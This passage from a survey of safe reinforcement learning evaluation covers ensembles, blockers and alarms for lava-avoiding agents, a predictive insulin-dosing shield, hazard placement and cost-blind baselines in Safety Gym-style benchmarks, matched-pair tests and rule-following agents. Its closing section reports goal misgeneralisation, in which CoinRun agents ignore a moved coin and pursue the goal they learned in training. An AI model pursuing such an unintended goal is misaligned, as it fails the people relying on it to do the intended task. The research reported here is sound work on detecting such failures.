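As an invented example, suppose an agent has lava to its left. Eight networks value a move left at −0.9, but the ninth wrongly values it at 0.8. All nine value a move up at 0.5. An agent using only the ninth network would move into the lava. The average for left is (8 × −0.9 + 0.8) / 9, or about −0.71, so an agent using the average moves up. Kenton and colleagues show a real case in which one of the nine networks gave the highest value to the fatal move and the average did not. The method relies on the networks making different mistakes, but they may share some because all nine learn from the same layouts.

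The other remedy was a blocker, a second network that predicts whether an action will immediately cause a catastrophe. During training, the researchers recorded each situation, the agent's action and whether the agent then touched the lava. They trained the blocker on these records afterwards. At test time, the DQN proposes its best action. If the blocker's predicted probability of catastrophe is above a threshold, the blocker rejects the action and the DQN proposes its next-best one. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

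Both remedies cut catastrophes substantially, even with few training layouts, but neither eliminated them. With more than 100 training layouts, a DQN with a blocker also solved fewer test layouts than one without. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms and stopped the agent from making safe moves. They argue that avoiding catastrophes would matter much more in the real world than solving most layouts, which is reasonable as long as the robot still completes some of its tasks.

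### When the harm comes several steps later

Kenton and colleagues then moved to CoinRun, the platform game from Cobbe and colleagues' overfitting study. The agent starts on the left and has to run and jump past obstacles to a coin on the right. (Other researchers later moved the coin to find out what goal agents had learned, which is a separate question from whether they avoid lava.)

Kenton and colleagues cut training from 256 million steps to 10 million by removing every obstacle except lava and leaving the agent six actions. They used the PPO algorithm to train groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. They combined the agents in each group by majority vote or by averaging their preferences over actions.

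This time, combining the agents helped only with 10 training levels, and only slightly. Otherwise, the groups fell into the lava about as often as a single agent did on average. Agents again did much worse on test levels than on training levels.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the gridworld, harm comes exactly one step after the bad move, whereas in CoinRun it is delayed. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, explains in a blog post that a jump can take about five steps to land in lava and that the agent can't change course in the air. A blocker like the one in the gridworld detects only the last action before the harm, so it would react too late, when every available action ends in lava.

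OATML also suggests that combining agents can make their behaviour incoherent. For example, an agent might be able to clear a lava pit with either a short run-up and an early jump or a long run-up and a late one. If the vote switches plans after a few steps, the agent may jump at a moment that fits neither plan. This does less damage in the gridworld because the agent carries no momentum from one move to the next.

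The rewards are another possible reason. In the gridworld, agents lost 1 point for touching lava and nothing for running out of time. In the modified CoinRun, they lost 5 points for either a bad jump or running out of time. The CoinRun agents therefore had little incentive to wait safely rather than risk a bad jump, even though the researchers counted only the bad jump as a catastrophe. No experiment in the paper separates these explanations. One way would be to let agents steer in mid-air and check whether combining agents then reduces deaths.

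A robot that fetches objects can cause immediate or delayed damage. Its gripper can crack a vase by closing on it, or it can tug a tablecloth and make the vase slide off the far edge two seconds later, when letting go no longer helps.

### Calling for help

Since combining the agents didn't prevent the falls, Kenton and colleagues tried using the group as an alarm. Each agent has its own estimate of the reward still to come. If the five estimates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is large when the agents disagree, the warning score is

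$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$$

where the researchers choose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When $U$ crosses a threshold, the agent asks a person to intervene. The idea is that disagreement marks unfamiliar situations, where training layouts gave the agents too little evidence to settle on one answer.

The researchers tested the score on 1,000 new levels to see how well it predicted a fall within a given number of steps. With 10 training levels and a one-step warning, including the disagreement gave clearly better predictions than using the mean alone. The advantage shrank with a ten-step warning or more training levels.

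The alarm is most accurate when there is least time to act on it. One step before landing in lava, the agent is already in the air, so a person could help only by stopping it mid-jump. Stepping in that late might be possible with a slow robot arm, but not with a falling vase. A ten-step warning would come before most jumps, but it was much less accurate.

False alarms are a further problem when accidents are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 comes just before an accident, and the alarm catches 90% of those steps but goes off on 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 steps, it would give an average of 0.9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Kenton and colleagues measured how well the score separates dangerous moments from safe ones at every threshold. This is a sensible way to compare alarms, but it doesn't show whether a person would tolerate the number of false warnings any of them gives.

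### From new layouts to new patients

The agents in these experiments were trained with penalties in the reward, not with a cost budget. In their diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues tested algorithms designed to stay within a budget. As described earlier, seven of the eight algorithms met two clinical safety standards on the patient they had trained on but met neither on unseen patients.

But a new patient is a different kind of change from a new layout. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the starting state from changes in the dynamics. The starting state changes when, for example, an agent begins on the right side of a grid instead of the bottom, and the dynamics change when obstacles that used to stand still now move. Kenton and colleagues changed only the starting state, while Kwon and colleagues'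 new patients changed the dynamics, because the same dose of insulin lowers one person's glucose more than another's.

The agent also cannot observe this change directly. It receives 14 numbers, including the latest glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time since the last meal, but none of them gives the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The agent therefore has no sign that a patient is unusually sensitive until the insulin starts to work, whereas it can see a moved lava square before taking a step.

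The harm is delayed as well. If the agent recommends a second dose before the first has taken full effect, the two can add up and push glucose dangerously low an hour or more later. Kwon and colleagues tried to prevent this with a shield, a program that checks the agent's actions and overrides or discourages unsafe ones. (*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests shields on the changed-layout problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds*.)

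At each decision, the shield takes the doses the policy rates highest and pairs each with every possible meal size. For each pair, a learned model predicts the patient's glucose over the coming period, up to two hours in the accuracy tests. The clinical safe range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, but the shield applies stricter limits, such as 80 at the lower end, to allow for prediction errors. It then changes the policy's probabilities:

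$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)=\text{softmax}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s)+M(s,a)\big)$$

For an action with a dangerous forecast, $M$ is a penalty of −5, −10 or −15, and softmax rescales the results to add up to 1. A penalty of −5 divides the action's odds relative to an unpenalised one by about 150, so a dangerous dose becomes unlikely but not impossible. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield stops forecasting, blocks all insulin and calls for sugar. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it does not intervene, because small forecast errors in this range made it overreact.

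The table shows how many of the eight algorithms met both clinical standards (more than 80% of time in the target range and a risk index below 5). The counts are based on the average scores that Kwon and colleagues report for each type of diabetes.

| Type of diabetes | Met both without shield | Met both with shield | Change in time in range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 6 | −0.2 to +8.1 |
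| Type 2 with insulin pump | 1 | 5 | +2.0 to +14.2 |
| Type 2 without pump | 0 | 3 | +0.7 to +11.8 |

This is a large improvement without retraining any policy, but ten of the 24 combinations still fall short of the standards. In patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose swing more widely under three algorithms. The shield couldn't make PCPO safe, which was already dangerous in training, because it mostly chooses among actions that the policy rates highly.

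A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. It responded to high glucose with a large dose, which pushed glucose too low, and then responded to the low with a meal, which raised glucose again. The forecasts help because they predict a dose's later effects, which neither fixed rules nor the gridworld blocker could do.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee. Suppose the model overestimates future glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the shield's lower limit is $70+\varepsilon$, then any action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof is sound, but the condition may not hold for a new patient. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and each seven-day test contained 2,016 decisions.

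The forecasting model also has an advantage over the policies. It adjusts to each patient using that patient's recent readings, so part of the system adapts during the test even though the policy stays fixed. It was trained on 15 simulated days of data per age group, and if those days included the test patients, then unlike the policies, it had already been trained on their data.

### What this means for objects

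These failures can also occur in tests with objects. A robot that has learned to avoid vases may still break some in new rooms, so the crossed design needs its baseline of familiar goals and hazards.

The distinction between local and delayed harm also applies to household tasks. A test in which the robot can only damage things by touching them does not cover a vase that slides off the table with the tablecloth. Household objects can also have hidden dynamics. For example, a vase may look like the training vases but be much heavier at the top.

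The remedies carry over less easily. The lava was the same red square in every layout, so the blocker never had to classify an unfamiliar object as safe or dangerous. The diabetes shield's task was even easier, because glucose below 70 mg/dL is low for every patient and a sensor measures it directly. A household robot has no sensor for danger. To block a grab at a bottle of drain cleaner, its shield would have to predict what happens if the bottle tips over and classify the spill as harmful.

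## Placing hazards and background objects in an episode

A robot that doesn't recognise vases can still cross a room full of them without breaking any if none is in its way. A low breakage count in held-out rooms is therefore informative only if a robot that ignored the vases would have broken some, which depends on where the evaluator puts them.

### From a list of categories to a finished room

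The evaluator first picks categories for each role from the training or held-out side of the split. Letting some categories change roles between episodes keeps the robot from succeeding with a fixed list of things to avoid.

The next step is to draw a position for each object. Safety Gym's environment builder lets the user choose a separate random placement area for each kind of object, but separate areas can reveal which objects are hazards. If the vases always stand along the left wall, a robot can stay safe by keeping to the right. Placing hazards and background objects at random in the same area removes that clue.

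Minimum distances then keep objects from starting too close to the robot or to each other. If a vase touches the robot at the start, the robot incurs cost before it acts, and if one is pressed against the mug, the robot may be unable to grasp the mug safely. The evaluator can redraw an object's position until it is far enough from everything already in the room.

*MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) set a minimum distance between objects in MultiON 2.0, a set of simulated homes in which an agent must find several objects in a given order. Objects were at least 0.6 m apart in training and at least 1.3 m apart in validation and test, measured along the shortest walkable route. The researchers widened the spacing to make the test harder, presumably because the agent then has to search further. In a safety test, wider spacing could make the task easier, because the hazards would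 crowd the robot less. Keeping the spacing the same and changing only the objects is simpler.

Finally, the evaluator checks that a safe route exists. A program can divide the floor into small squares, mark every square within contact distance of a hazard as blocked, and search outward from the robot's starting square through the remaining squares. If the search reaches the goal, a route exists. The check has to account for the width of the robot and anything it will carry, and the route has to be short enough to finish within the episode's step limit.

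Unless someone checks that the hazards leave a path to the goal, a robot that rightly stops to avoid them scores nothing and can look incompetent. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, trained agents in Safety Gym rooms with four buttons and eight randomly placed hazards. They suggest that some dips in reward occurred because hazards blocked the path to the correct button and the agent couldn't move.

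MultiON 2.0 checks for a path between the start and the goal location before inserting the objects. That is fine when bumping into an object does no harm, but a safety test has to run the check after placing the last hazard. Discarding blocked rooms leaves a set with fewer hazards lined up between the robot and the goal than random placement would produce, so evaluators should publish the share of rooms they discarded.

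### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym has five kinds of object that can incur cost. It uses the word "hazards" only for the circles on the floor, but the word has a broader meaning here.

| Object | How it behaves | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Being inside it |
| Vase | A small block that slides when pushed | Touching or moving it |
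| Pillar | A fixed, solid obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | One of several fixed targets | Pressing the wrong one |
| Gremlin | An object that moves by itself | Touching it |

The robot's task is to reach a goal area, press the right button or push a box to a goal. Each task has three levels, with no dangers at level 0, some at level 1 and many packed closely together at level 2. At level 1 of the reaching task, the robot has to avoid the circles, but hitting the single vase in the room incurs no cost. Level 2 has more circles and more vases, and hitting a vase incurs a cost.

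Whenever the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere and the rest of the room stays the same. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a capable robot crosses the same room many times. Ray and colleagues say their builder supports held-out splits and that the standard rooms allow many natural choices of split.

In Safety Gym, the robot mostly doesn't need to recognise objects, because it has a separate simulated lidar, a distance sensor, for each kind. One sensor detects only vases, for example, and another only pillars. The robot still has to learn how to respond to each kind. Safety Gym is therefore a good test of avoiding familiar hazards in new layouts, but a poor test of avoiding new kinds of hazard, because a new kind would need a sensor channel the policy had never received.

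Later benchmarks kept the basic design and added to it. Yang and colleagues' HazardWorld, for example, is partly built on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) classifies dangers by whether the robot can pass through them, how they move (not at all, when pushed or by themselves), and whether they lie on the floor or float in the air. It also adds "ghosts", which move slowly towards the robot. Replacing eight fixed hazards with eight ghosts under the same cost rule significantly raised the cost incurred by an algorithm that ignores cost, whichever robot it controlled. Ghosts need less careful placement because they come to the robot, but they mainly test whether it can dodge.

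*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds tasks of this sort to run entirely on a graphics processor. Its version of the reaching task has 12 pass-through hazards at level 1, 8 pass-through and 8 solid hazards at level 2, and 12 pass-through and 8 solid hazards at level 3, where some are cubes instead of cylinders. The cost of being inside a cylindrical hazard increases towards its centre.

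CRAX is fast enough to make more thorough designs practical. On one task, training a standard algorithm for 500 million steps took 13 minutes on a single processor. At that rate, the 25 training runs in the fully crossed design described earlier would take under six hours.

CRAX can also replace the labelled sensors with camera images, so the robot has to find the hazards itself. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even one that ignored cost. On the other three, rewards fell and the cost limit became harder to meet. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so these results provide little evidence about large pretrained robot models. They do suggest that much of the success on such benchmarks depends on sensors that identify each object for the robot.

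### How often a hazard is in the way

Random placement leaves many episodes in which the hazards don't matter. Suppose a robot drives straight to a mug 2 m away in an arena of 4 m by 4 m, and hits a vase if its centre comes within 0.3 m of the vase's centre. The dangerous zone is a strip 2 m long and 0.6 m wide with a half-circle at each end. With path length $L$ and contact radius $r$, its area is

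$$A = 2rL+\pi r^2 = 2(0.3)(2)+\pi(0.3)^2 \approx 1.48\ \text{m}^2$$

The arena covers 16 m², so a single vase placed uniformly at random lies in the strip in about 9% of episodes. With $n$ vases placed independently, the chance that at least one is in the way is

$$P_n = 1-\Big(1-\frac{A}{16}\Big)^n$$

For eight vases this comes to about 54%. The calculation ignores the edges of the arena and any spacing rules. Spacing rules can matter a lot. If no vase may stand within 0.5 m of the robot's starting point or the mug, for example, much of the strip is excluded and the chance for a single vase drops by half.

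| Vases | At least one in the way, no spacing rule | At least one in the way, 0.5 m kept clear at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 32% | 17% |
| 8 | 54% | 30% |
| 16 | 79% | 52% |

So a robot that cannot see vases would avoid touching the vase in 91% of one-vase episodes. The evaluator would need 31 such episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it touch a vase at least once.

Adding vases helps, but it also crowds rooms and leaves few safe routes. The alternative is to place a hazard on the direct route. *ForesightSafety-VLA*, a robot benchmark, deliberately injects hazards into its scenes. If the direct route is always blocked, the robot can learn to swerve every time without checking for a hazard. Placing the hazard on the route in about half of the training and test episodes, and off to one side in the rest, prevents this.

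Safety Gym partly avoids the problem by sending the robot to one goal after another. A robot that makes thirty trips across a room with a dozen hazards will almost certainly encounter at least one hazard. A household robot that fetches only one mug per episode may not encounter any.

### Running a robot that ignores hazards

The geometry gives only a rough estimate, because real policies don't drive in straight lines. The evaluator should therefore run a policy that ignores hazards in the same rooms and record its cost. Ray and colleagues also included algorithms that ignore cost, to show that doing the task well does not automatically keep the robot safe.

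There are two ways to build such a baseline. A cost-blind policy sees the hazards but is trained only on reward. A hazard-blind policy has its hazard sensors switched off, or has the hazards erased from its camera image. When the hazards are solid, as pillars are, a cost-blind robot may learn to avoid them because they slow it down, whereas a hazard-blind robot runs into them. Cost-blind policies are more common in the literature, and they suit a test of whether training on cost made the robot safer. Testing whether the robot needs to see the hazards at all requires a hazard-blind policy.

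Tomilin and colleagues report results on all their tasks for a version of PPO that ignores cost, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The table shows four of these tasks. In Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target among flat hazards. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot steps between danger zones on a path, and in Humanoid Height, a two-legged robot moves under a low ceiling.

| Task | Cost at level 1 | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 3 |
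|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal (reaching goals) | 100.4 | 97.3 | 192.7 |
| Reacher Reach | 84.8 | 74.1 | 105.6 |
| Walker Pathway | 15.0 | 21.8 | 36.7 |
| Humanoid Height | 20.2 | 52.1 | 53.8 |

Staying within the cost budget on Point Goal is evidence that a robot has learned to avoid hazards, because a robot that ignores them incurs four times the limit. On the first two levels of Walker Pathway and the first level of Humanoid Height, even a robot that ignores cost stays within budget. At Walker Pathway's second level, cost-blind PPO earned the highest reward of any algorithm within the budget, so choosing the highest-reward policy that met the limit would have selected one that never learned about cost.

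The baseline also indicates difficulty better than the number of hazards does. Reacher Reach has four hazards at level 1 and seven at level 2, yet the cost-blind arm's cost fell from 84.8 to 74.1.

A simple way to use the baseline is to ask how much of its cost the tested policy avoided:

$$\text{share avoided} = 1-\frac{J_C(\pi)}{J_C(\pi_{\text{blind}})}$$

Zhao and colleagues do much the same in GUARD by dividing each algorithm's cost by that of a cost-blind one. On the first level of Point Goal, the algorithm CRPO had a cost of 24.8, so it avoided about 75% of the cost-blind algorithm's cost, and it gave up only 9% of the reward. In one pair of recorded episodes, CRPO reached 31 goals while driving round most of the hazards, and cost-blind PPO reached 33 by driving straight through them. On the first level of Walker Pathway, the constrained version of PPO had a cost of 16.6, slightly more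 than the version that ignores cost, so the share it avoided was negative. The algorithm had no reason to reduce a cost already within budget, so this wasn't a failure, but it does make the task useless for showing safety.

When a split holds out rooms, the baseline has to run in both the training and held-out rooms to show whether the held-out layouts are more dangerous for any robot.

### Two departures from random placement

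Grbic and Risi stopped placing hazards at random in one of their tasks, where the robot pushes a box to a goal. When the hazards, box and goal were all scattered over the same area, getting the box around the hazards was extremely difficult. They instead placed 20 hazards in a fixed five-by-four grid on the left of the map and put the box and the goal on the right. The robot always starts just left of the grid, so it has to get through the grid before it can begin pushing.

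This guarantees that every episode tests avoidance, and the separation makes the task learnable. But the grid never changes, so a robot could memorise one clear lane through it and ignore the hazards. The robot also never has to avoid hazards while pushing the box, when its attention to the box may make it most likely to touch one. Moving the whole grid by a random amount in each episode would stop the robot from memorising a lane while keeping most of the benefit. CRAX instead handles the same difficulty by letting the box pass through hazards and counting cost only when the robot touches them.

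Each home in MultiON 2.0 contains eight objects, of which $n$ are goals and $8-n$ are distractors. Unusually, the distractors come from the same set of categories as the goals, so an object that is a distractor in one episode can be a goal in the next. The agent therefore can't learn that some objects are always worth approaching. It has to compare what it sees with the current request, because declaring the wrong object found ends the episode. Any object can also appear in any room, so knowing that pans belong in kitchens doesn't help.

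Raychaudhuri and colleagues measured the effect of distractors by testing four agents in homes with and without them. Agents had to find three objects in each episode, and "progress" is the average share they found.

| Agent | Progress without distractors | Progress with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| MOPA (separate detector, map and navigation) | 54% | 54% |
| No-Map | 13% | 6% |
| ObjRecogMap | 18% | 10% |
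| ProjNeuralMap | 19% | 9% |

The three weaker agents are single networks trained end to end on a different collection of homes. Distractors roughly halved their progress, which suggests that they found some of the goals in the emptier homes by chance. MOPA identifies each object before deciding where to go, and its progress did not fall. The distractors posed no danger, so the results measure confusion about goals and not about hazards.

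### What background objects do

Hazards raise a similar problem. If a room contains only a mug, which is the goal, and a vase, a robot that avoids everything except the goal will get the mug and never touch the vase. It will behave exactly like a robot that knows vases are fragile, so running more episodes in such rooms can't distinguish the two.

Background objects can help show whether a robot recognises hazards or just avoids every object, but only if it gains something by treating the two differently. A heavy bookcase does not help, because any sensible robot would go round it. An empty cardboard box on the direct route is better, since the robot can save time by nudging it aside. If the robot pushes boxes aside but steers round vases, it must be telling them apart somehow. If it steers round both, it may be safe, but the test has not shown that it recognises a hazard.

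The household might reasonably prefer the robot that avoids everything, but that robot has trouble in crowded rooms. In a hallway with a box on one side and a vase on the other, a robot that keeps the same wide distance from every object can't get through, or it may pass too close to the vase to stay clear of the box.

Familiarity can also reveal which objects are hazards. If a test introduces drain cleaner as a new hazard and surrounds it with boxes and books from training, a robot that avoids anything it hasn't seen before will pass. The evaluator can catch this by adding unfamiliar harmless objects, such as a new kind of toy, as often as unfamiliar hazards. Position and number also need to be balanced between hazards and harmless objects. If rooms always contain one hazard and five background objects, the robot can identify the hazard as the object that appears only once.

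### Background objects that can break

Some objects are treated as background only because nobody assigned a cost to hitting them, not because hitting them is harmless. In Safety Gym's level 1, for example, the robot can knock a vase across the room while the recorded cost stays at zero. The average cost over such episodes is also zero, even though a person watching would see the damage.

Researchers call unintended damage of this sort a side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) designed *SafeLife 1.0* to measure it. The environment follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earn points for creating or removing particular patterns, and can easily destroy unrelated ones in the process. Many patterns change by themselves, so the program compares the board after the agent's actions with the board as it would have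 developed if the agent had done nothing, rather than with the starting board. Agents trained with PPO earned good rewards but caused large side effects.

The same test would work for the fetching robot in simulation. The evaluator runs the simulation once with the robot on and once with it off, then lists the differences between the two runs, leaving out the mug the robot was told to move. This catches a broken vase even if no cost function covers it. But it also counts a nudged cardboard box, so someone still has to decide which changes matter. For a test of hazard recognition, it's safest to use background objects that can't be damaged and to measure side effects separately.

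### Matched pairs

Even with good background objects, an average over random rooms mixes the effect of the hazard with the effects of everything else that varies. For example, the vases may happen to stand in wider aisles than the boxes. A matched pair of episodes removes this noise because the two are identical except that one has a hazard where the other has a harmless counterpart.

To build a pair, the evaluator generates a complete room, picks a spot on the robot's likely route and saves the room twice, with a vase there in one copy and a cardboard box of about the same size in the other. Everything else stays the same, including the robot's starting position and the mug. If the policy or the simulator uses random numbers, the evaluator should start both copies from the same seed or run each copy several times.

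The table gives invented results for three robots on 100 pairs.

| Robot | Touched the vase | Touched the box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| G | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| H | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Robot F treats the two objects differently. Robot G avoids everything, and Robot H ignores both objects. A test with only the vase rooms would give F and G the same score.

Pairs also reduce the amount of data needed to detect a difference. Suppose Robot F touched both objects in 4 pairs, neither in 39, only the vase in 1 and only the box in 56. Only the 57 pairs in which it touched one object but not the other help show whether it distinguishes them. If it didn't, those pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split of 56 to 1 would be practically impossible by chance.

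*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related test for models that plan household tasks from images. Many dangers in these tasks arise from the agent's own actions, such as leaving a burner on after cooking. The test set, ObjectShift, contains 147 variants of existing tasks, each with one neutral or hazardous object added. Before safety training, the model completed 89.9% of these variants but only 5.1% safely. After training, it completed fewer overall (81.9%) but more safely (35.5%).

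The paper is inconsistent about that last result. Its introduction reports that safe completion rose from 4.8% to 46.9% for unseen objects, but its results table lists those figures under a different set, in which the researchers replaced the objects the task was about. Whichever is correct, the increase was about sevenfold or more. The table averages over neutral and hazardous additions, so neither figure shows whether the model recognises the added hazards. Separate rates for the two, from otherwise identical tasks, would show whether it does.

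Lee and colleagues train on more strictly matched pairs. They take an episode in which the agent did something unsafe, return the simulator to the step that caused it, and obtain a safe action for that step. The model then learns from the contrast between the two actions, since everything before them is identical. After this training, the agent completed the original tasks safely in 28.1% of episodes, compared with 0% after training on whole safe and unsafe episodes, which differ in many other ways.

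That contrast supports the idea that unrelated differences obscure the safety signal. But imitating safe episodes gave 21.9%, and the two rates are consistent with 9 successes out of 32 for the paired method and 7 for imitation, so the paired method's advantage may be luck. On ObjectShift, imitation reached 34.7%, almost the same as the paired method.

### Could appearance explain the difference?

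A vase is more fragile than a cardboard box, but it is also shiny and curved, while the box is brown and square. If a robot treats them differently, it may be reacting only to their looks.

Raychaudhuri and colleagues made two versions of the same MultiON 2.0 episodes, one with coloured cylinders and one with realistic household objects in the same places. MOPA succeeded in 52% of episodes with the cylinders and 29% with the realistic objects. When the researchers gave it the correct label for each object, it succeeded in 81% of episodes in both versions, so the whole 23-point drop came from the difficulty of identifying the objects. An evaluator who used cylinders as harmless objects and realistic models as hazards could easily mistake such a drop for a reaction to danger.

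One remedy is to add a control pair in which only the appearance changes. Alongside the rooms with the vase and the plain box, the evaluator adds a third copy of the room containing a box with a strange colour and pattern. Suppose Robot F touches the plain box in 60 rooms, the patterned box in 58 and the vase in 5. Changing the box's appearance made almost no difference, so a general sensitivity to appearance probably doesn't explain why the robot rarely touches the vase. If another robot touches the patterned box in only 10 rooms, it is probably avoiding anything that looks unusual.

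Robot F may still have learned to avoid shiny, curved things, and the single patterned box used as a control can't rule that out. Using several vases, including a matt clay one, and several harmless objects, including a shiny steel bowl, makes such a shortcut less likely to work. But a robot has to use appearance in some way, so testers shouldn't mark it down for avoiding a harmless plastic copy that looks just like a glass vase.

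Other pairs change the meaning of a scene but keep the same objects or movement. *HazardArena*, another robot benchmark, pairs a safe situation with a dangerous one that calls for nearly the same movement, such as pouring water onto a plant and pouring it onto a power strip. If a robot waters the plant but refuses to pour water onto the power strip, the difficulty of the movement can't explain the difference, though the target's appearance still might.

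*EnvTrap* tests that explanation by including scenes with the critical spatial relation removed. In Choi and colleagues' example of a power strip below a plant, the evaluator would move the strip to the far end of the windowsill. The plant, the strip and the watering can are still in view, but watering is now safe. A robot that refuses in both scenes is reacting to the power strip itself, and one that waters in both has missed the danger.

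Moving the strip changes the image slightly, so this design needs a control too. The evaluator can slide the plant and the strip along the windowsill together, keeping one above the other. A robot that understands the danger should still refuse.

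## Unseen goals with familiar hazards

A robot that avoids vases while fetching mugs may not avoid them while fetching something else. To test this, the evaluator keeps the hazards from training and changes only the goal. This combination is one of the four cells in the crossed design.

### Three kinds of new goal

Researchers use "new goal" for at least three changes. The target object can be new, as when someone asks for a whisk and the robot has only fetched mugs and books. The location can be new, as when the mug stands in a corner where no goal object stood in training. Or the reward function can change while the objects and their places stay the same, as when the owner stops rewarding the robot for handing over mugs and starts rewarding it for loading them into the dishwasher. In all three cases, the cost function stays the same.

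Avoidance can fail differently in each case. A robot that learned to touch nothing except mugs and books will either leave the whisk alone or have to give up the habit that kept it safe. A robot that learned a few safe routes to the usual table may drive through a row of vases on its way to the corner. A new reward function usually means more training, which can overwrite what the robot learned about vases, especially if that training doesn't penalise breaking them.

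### New rewards under written rules

Yang and colleagues' HazardWorld benchmark mainly tests a change of reward. The written rule in each episode states what the agent must avoid but not how to earn reward. A budgetary rule limits how many times the agent may touch something dangerous, and a relational rule sets a minimum distance from it. A sequential rule makes something dangerous only after a certain event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

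Crowd workers wrote the rules by looking at a picture of the environment and the bare facts of a rule, such as "lava" and "5 times", and explaining the rule to another person in their own words. A student then removed answers that were off topic or unclear, which left 984 rules for a gridworld and 2,381 for a robot task built on Safety Gym. A random 80% of the rules were used for training and the rest for testing.

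| | Gridworld | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Training rules | 787 | 1,905 |
| Test rules | 197 | 476 |
| Training maps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Test maps | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewards in training | Ball 1, box 2, key 3 | 4 for reaching one goal position |
| Rewards at test | Ball 1, box 2, key −3 | 4 for each of five goal positions |

In the gridworld, an agent that collects everything earns 6 points in training but 0 at test, where the best possible score is 3. To get that score, the agent has to leave the key, which was worth the most in training. Picking up the key lowers the reward but adds no cost, so the key still isn't a hazard. The robot task mixes two kinds of change, since the four added goals are also new locations.

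The test sentences are unfamiliar, but the constraints they describe come from the same set as in training. For example, a test sentence may be a new way of saying that the agent can touch lava at most five times, a limit the agent has already trained under. HazardWorld therefore tests whether an agent can understand new wording and follow known rules while its goal changes, but not whether it can handle new kinds of danger.

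Yang and colleagues fine-tune the policy on the new rewards before they score it, so this isn't a zero-shot test of new goals either. The environment sends no cost signals during fine-tuning. This is realistic for a household, where an owner can easily tell the robot that it brought the right thing but may not be watching when it chips a vase.

### Keeping the rules in a separate network

Yang and colleagues' agent, POLCO, consists of two networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes as input the rule and the squares around the agent. It outputs a mask, a grid with a 1 on every square the rule makes dangerous and a 0 everywhere else. It also outputs a number $\hat h$, its estimate of how many violations the rule allows. For the rule "You can get in lava, but only once", a correct interpreter marks the lava squares and outputs $\hat h = 1$. For sequential rules, the interpreter also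 keeps track of where the agent has been.

The second network is the policy. It receives the view, the mask, the estimated limit and a running count of how far the agent has gone over that limit, and it picks a move.

The interpreter trains first, on scenes recorded while an agent moves at random. If $y_{ij}$ is the correct mark for a square, $\hat y_{ij}$ the predicted probability that the square is dangerous, and $h$ the true limit, the interpreter minimises two errors over its $n\times n$ view:

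$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} y_{ij}\log\hat y_{ij}+(1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat y_{ij})\Big],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{limit}}=\mathbb E\big[(h-\hat h)^2\big]$$

The policy then trains with PCPO, the algorithm that performed very poorly in the diabetes study, using the interpreter's predictions as costs. When the reward changes, Yang and colleagues freeze the interpreter and fine-tune only the policy. The interpreter's predictions presumably replace the missing cost signals, since the policy in the robot task keeps training with a constrained algorithm.

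The main baseline is a single network of about the same size, also trained with PCPO, that takes in the view and the text together and outputs a move. Yang and colleagues measured the average return and the excess cost, $\max(0, J_C-h)$, which is zero for any agent that stays within its limit.

In the gridworld, POLCO exceeded its limits by less than the single network and earned a higher return on all three types of rule. The single network earned little reward in most cases. POLCO also did better in most of the robot results. Across both settings, Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These are the best cases, and the charts have no error bars.

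Some of the single network's trouble came from unfamiliar wording rather than from the new goal. Yang and colleagues also ran a test with the old rewards and the new wording, and POLCO had the fewest violations there too. The single network stayed within its limits on relational rules in that test, but its reward was low.

POLCO also had training labels that the single network apparently lacked. The labels marked every dangerous square for POLCO's interpreter, whereas a network trained end to end has to learn from its costs which squares caused them. A fairer comparison would train the single network to predict the same labels as a side task. Without that comparison, the results support POLCO as a whole but don't show how much of its advantage comes from the separation.

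I still expect the separation to matter, because fine-tuning can't damage a frozen network. It also let Yang and colleagues combine rules by adding the masks together, so an agent trained on one rule at a time could follow several at once. The design is weaker when a danger depends on the goal. If the rule is to stay away from knives and someone asks for the knife, a frozen interpreter will still mark the knife as forbidden.

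### The coin that moved

HazardWorld's agents get extra training on their new goal. Without it, an agent may keep pursuing the old one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or flounders.

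Their best-known example uses CoinRun, the platform game from the lava experiments. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points. At test time, the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In training, running right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so nothing favoured one over the other.

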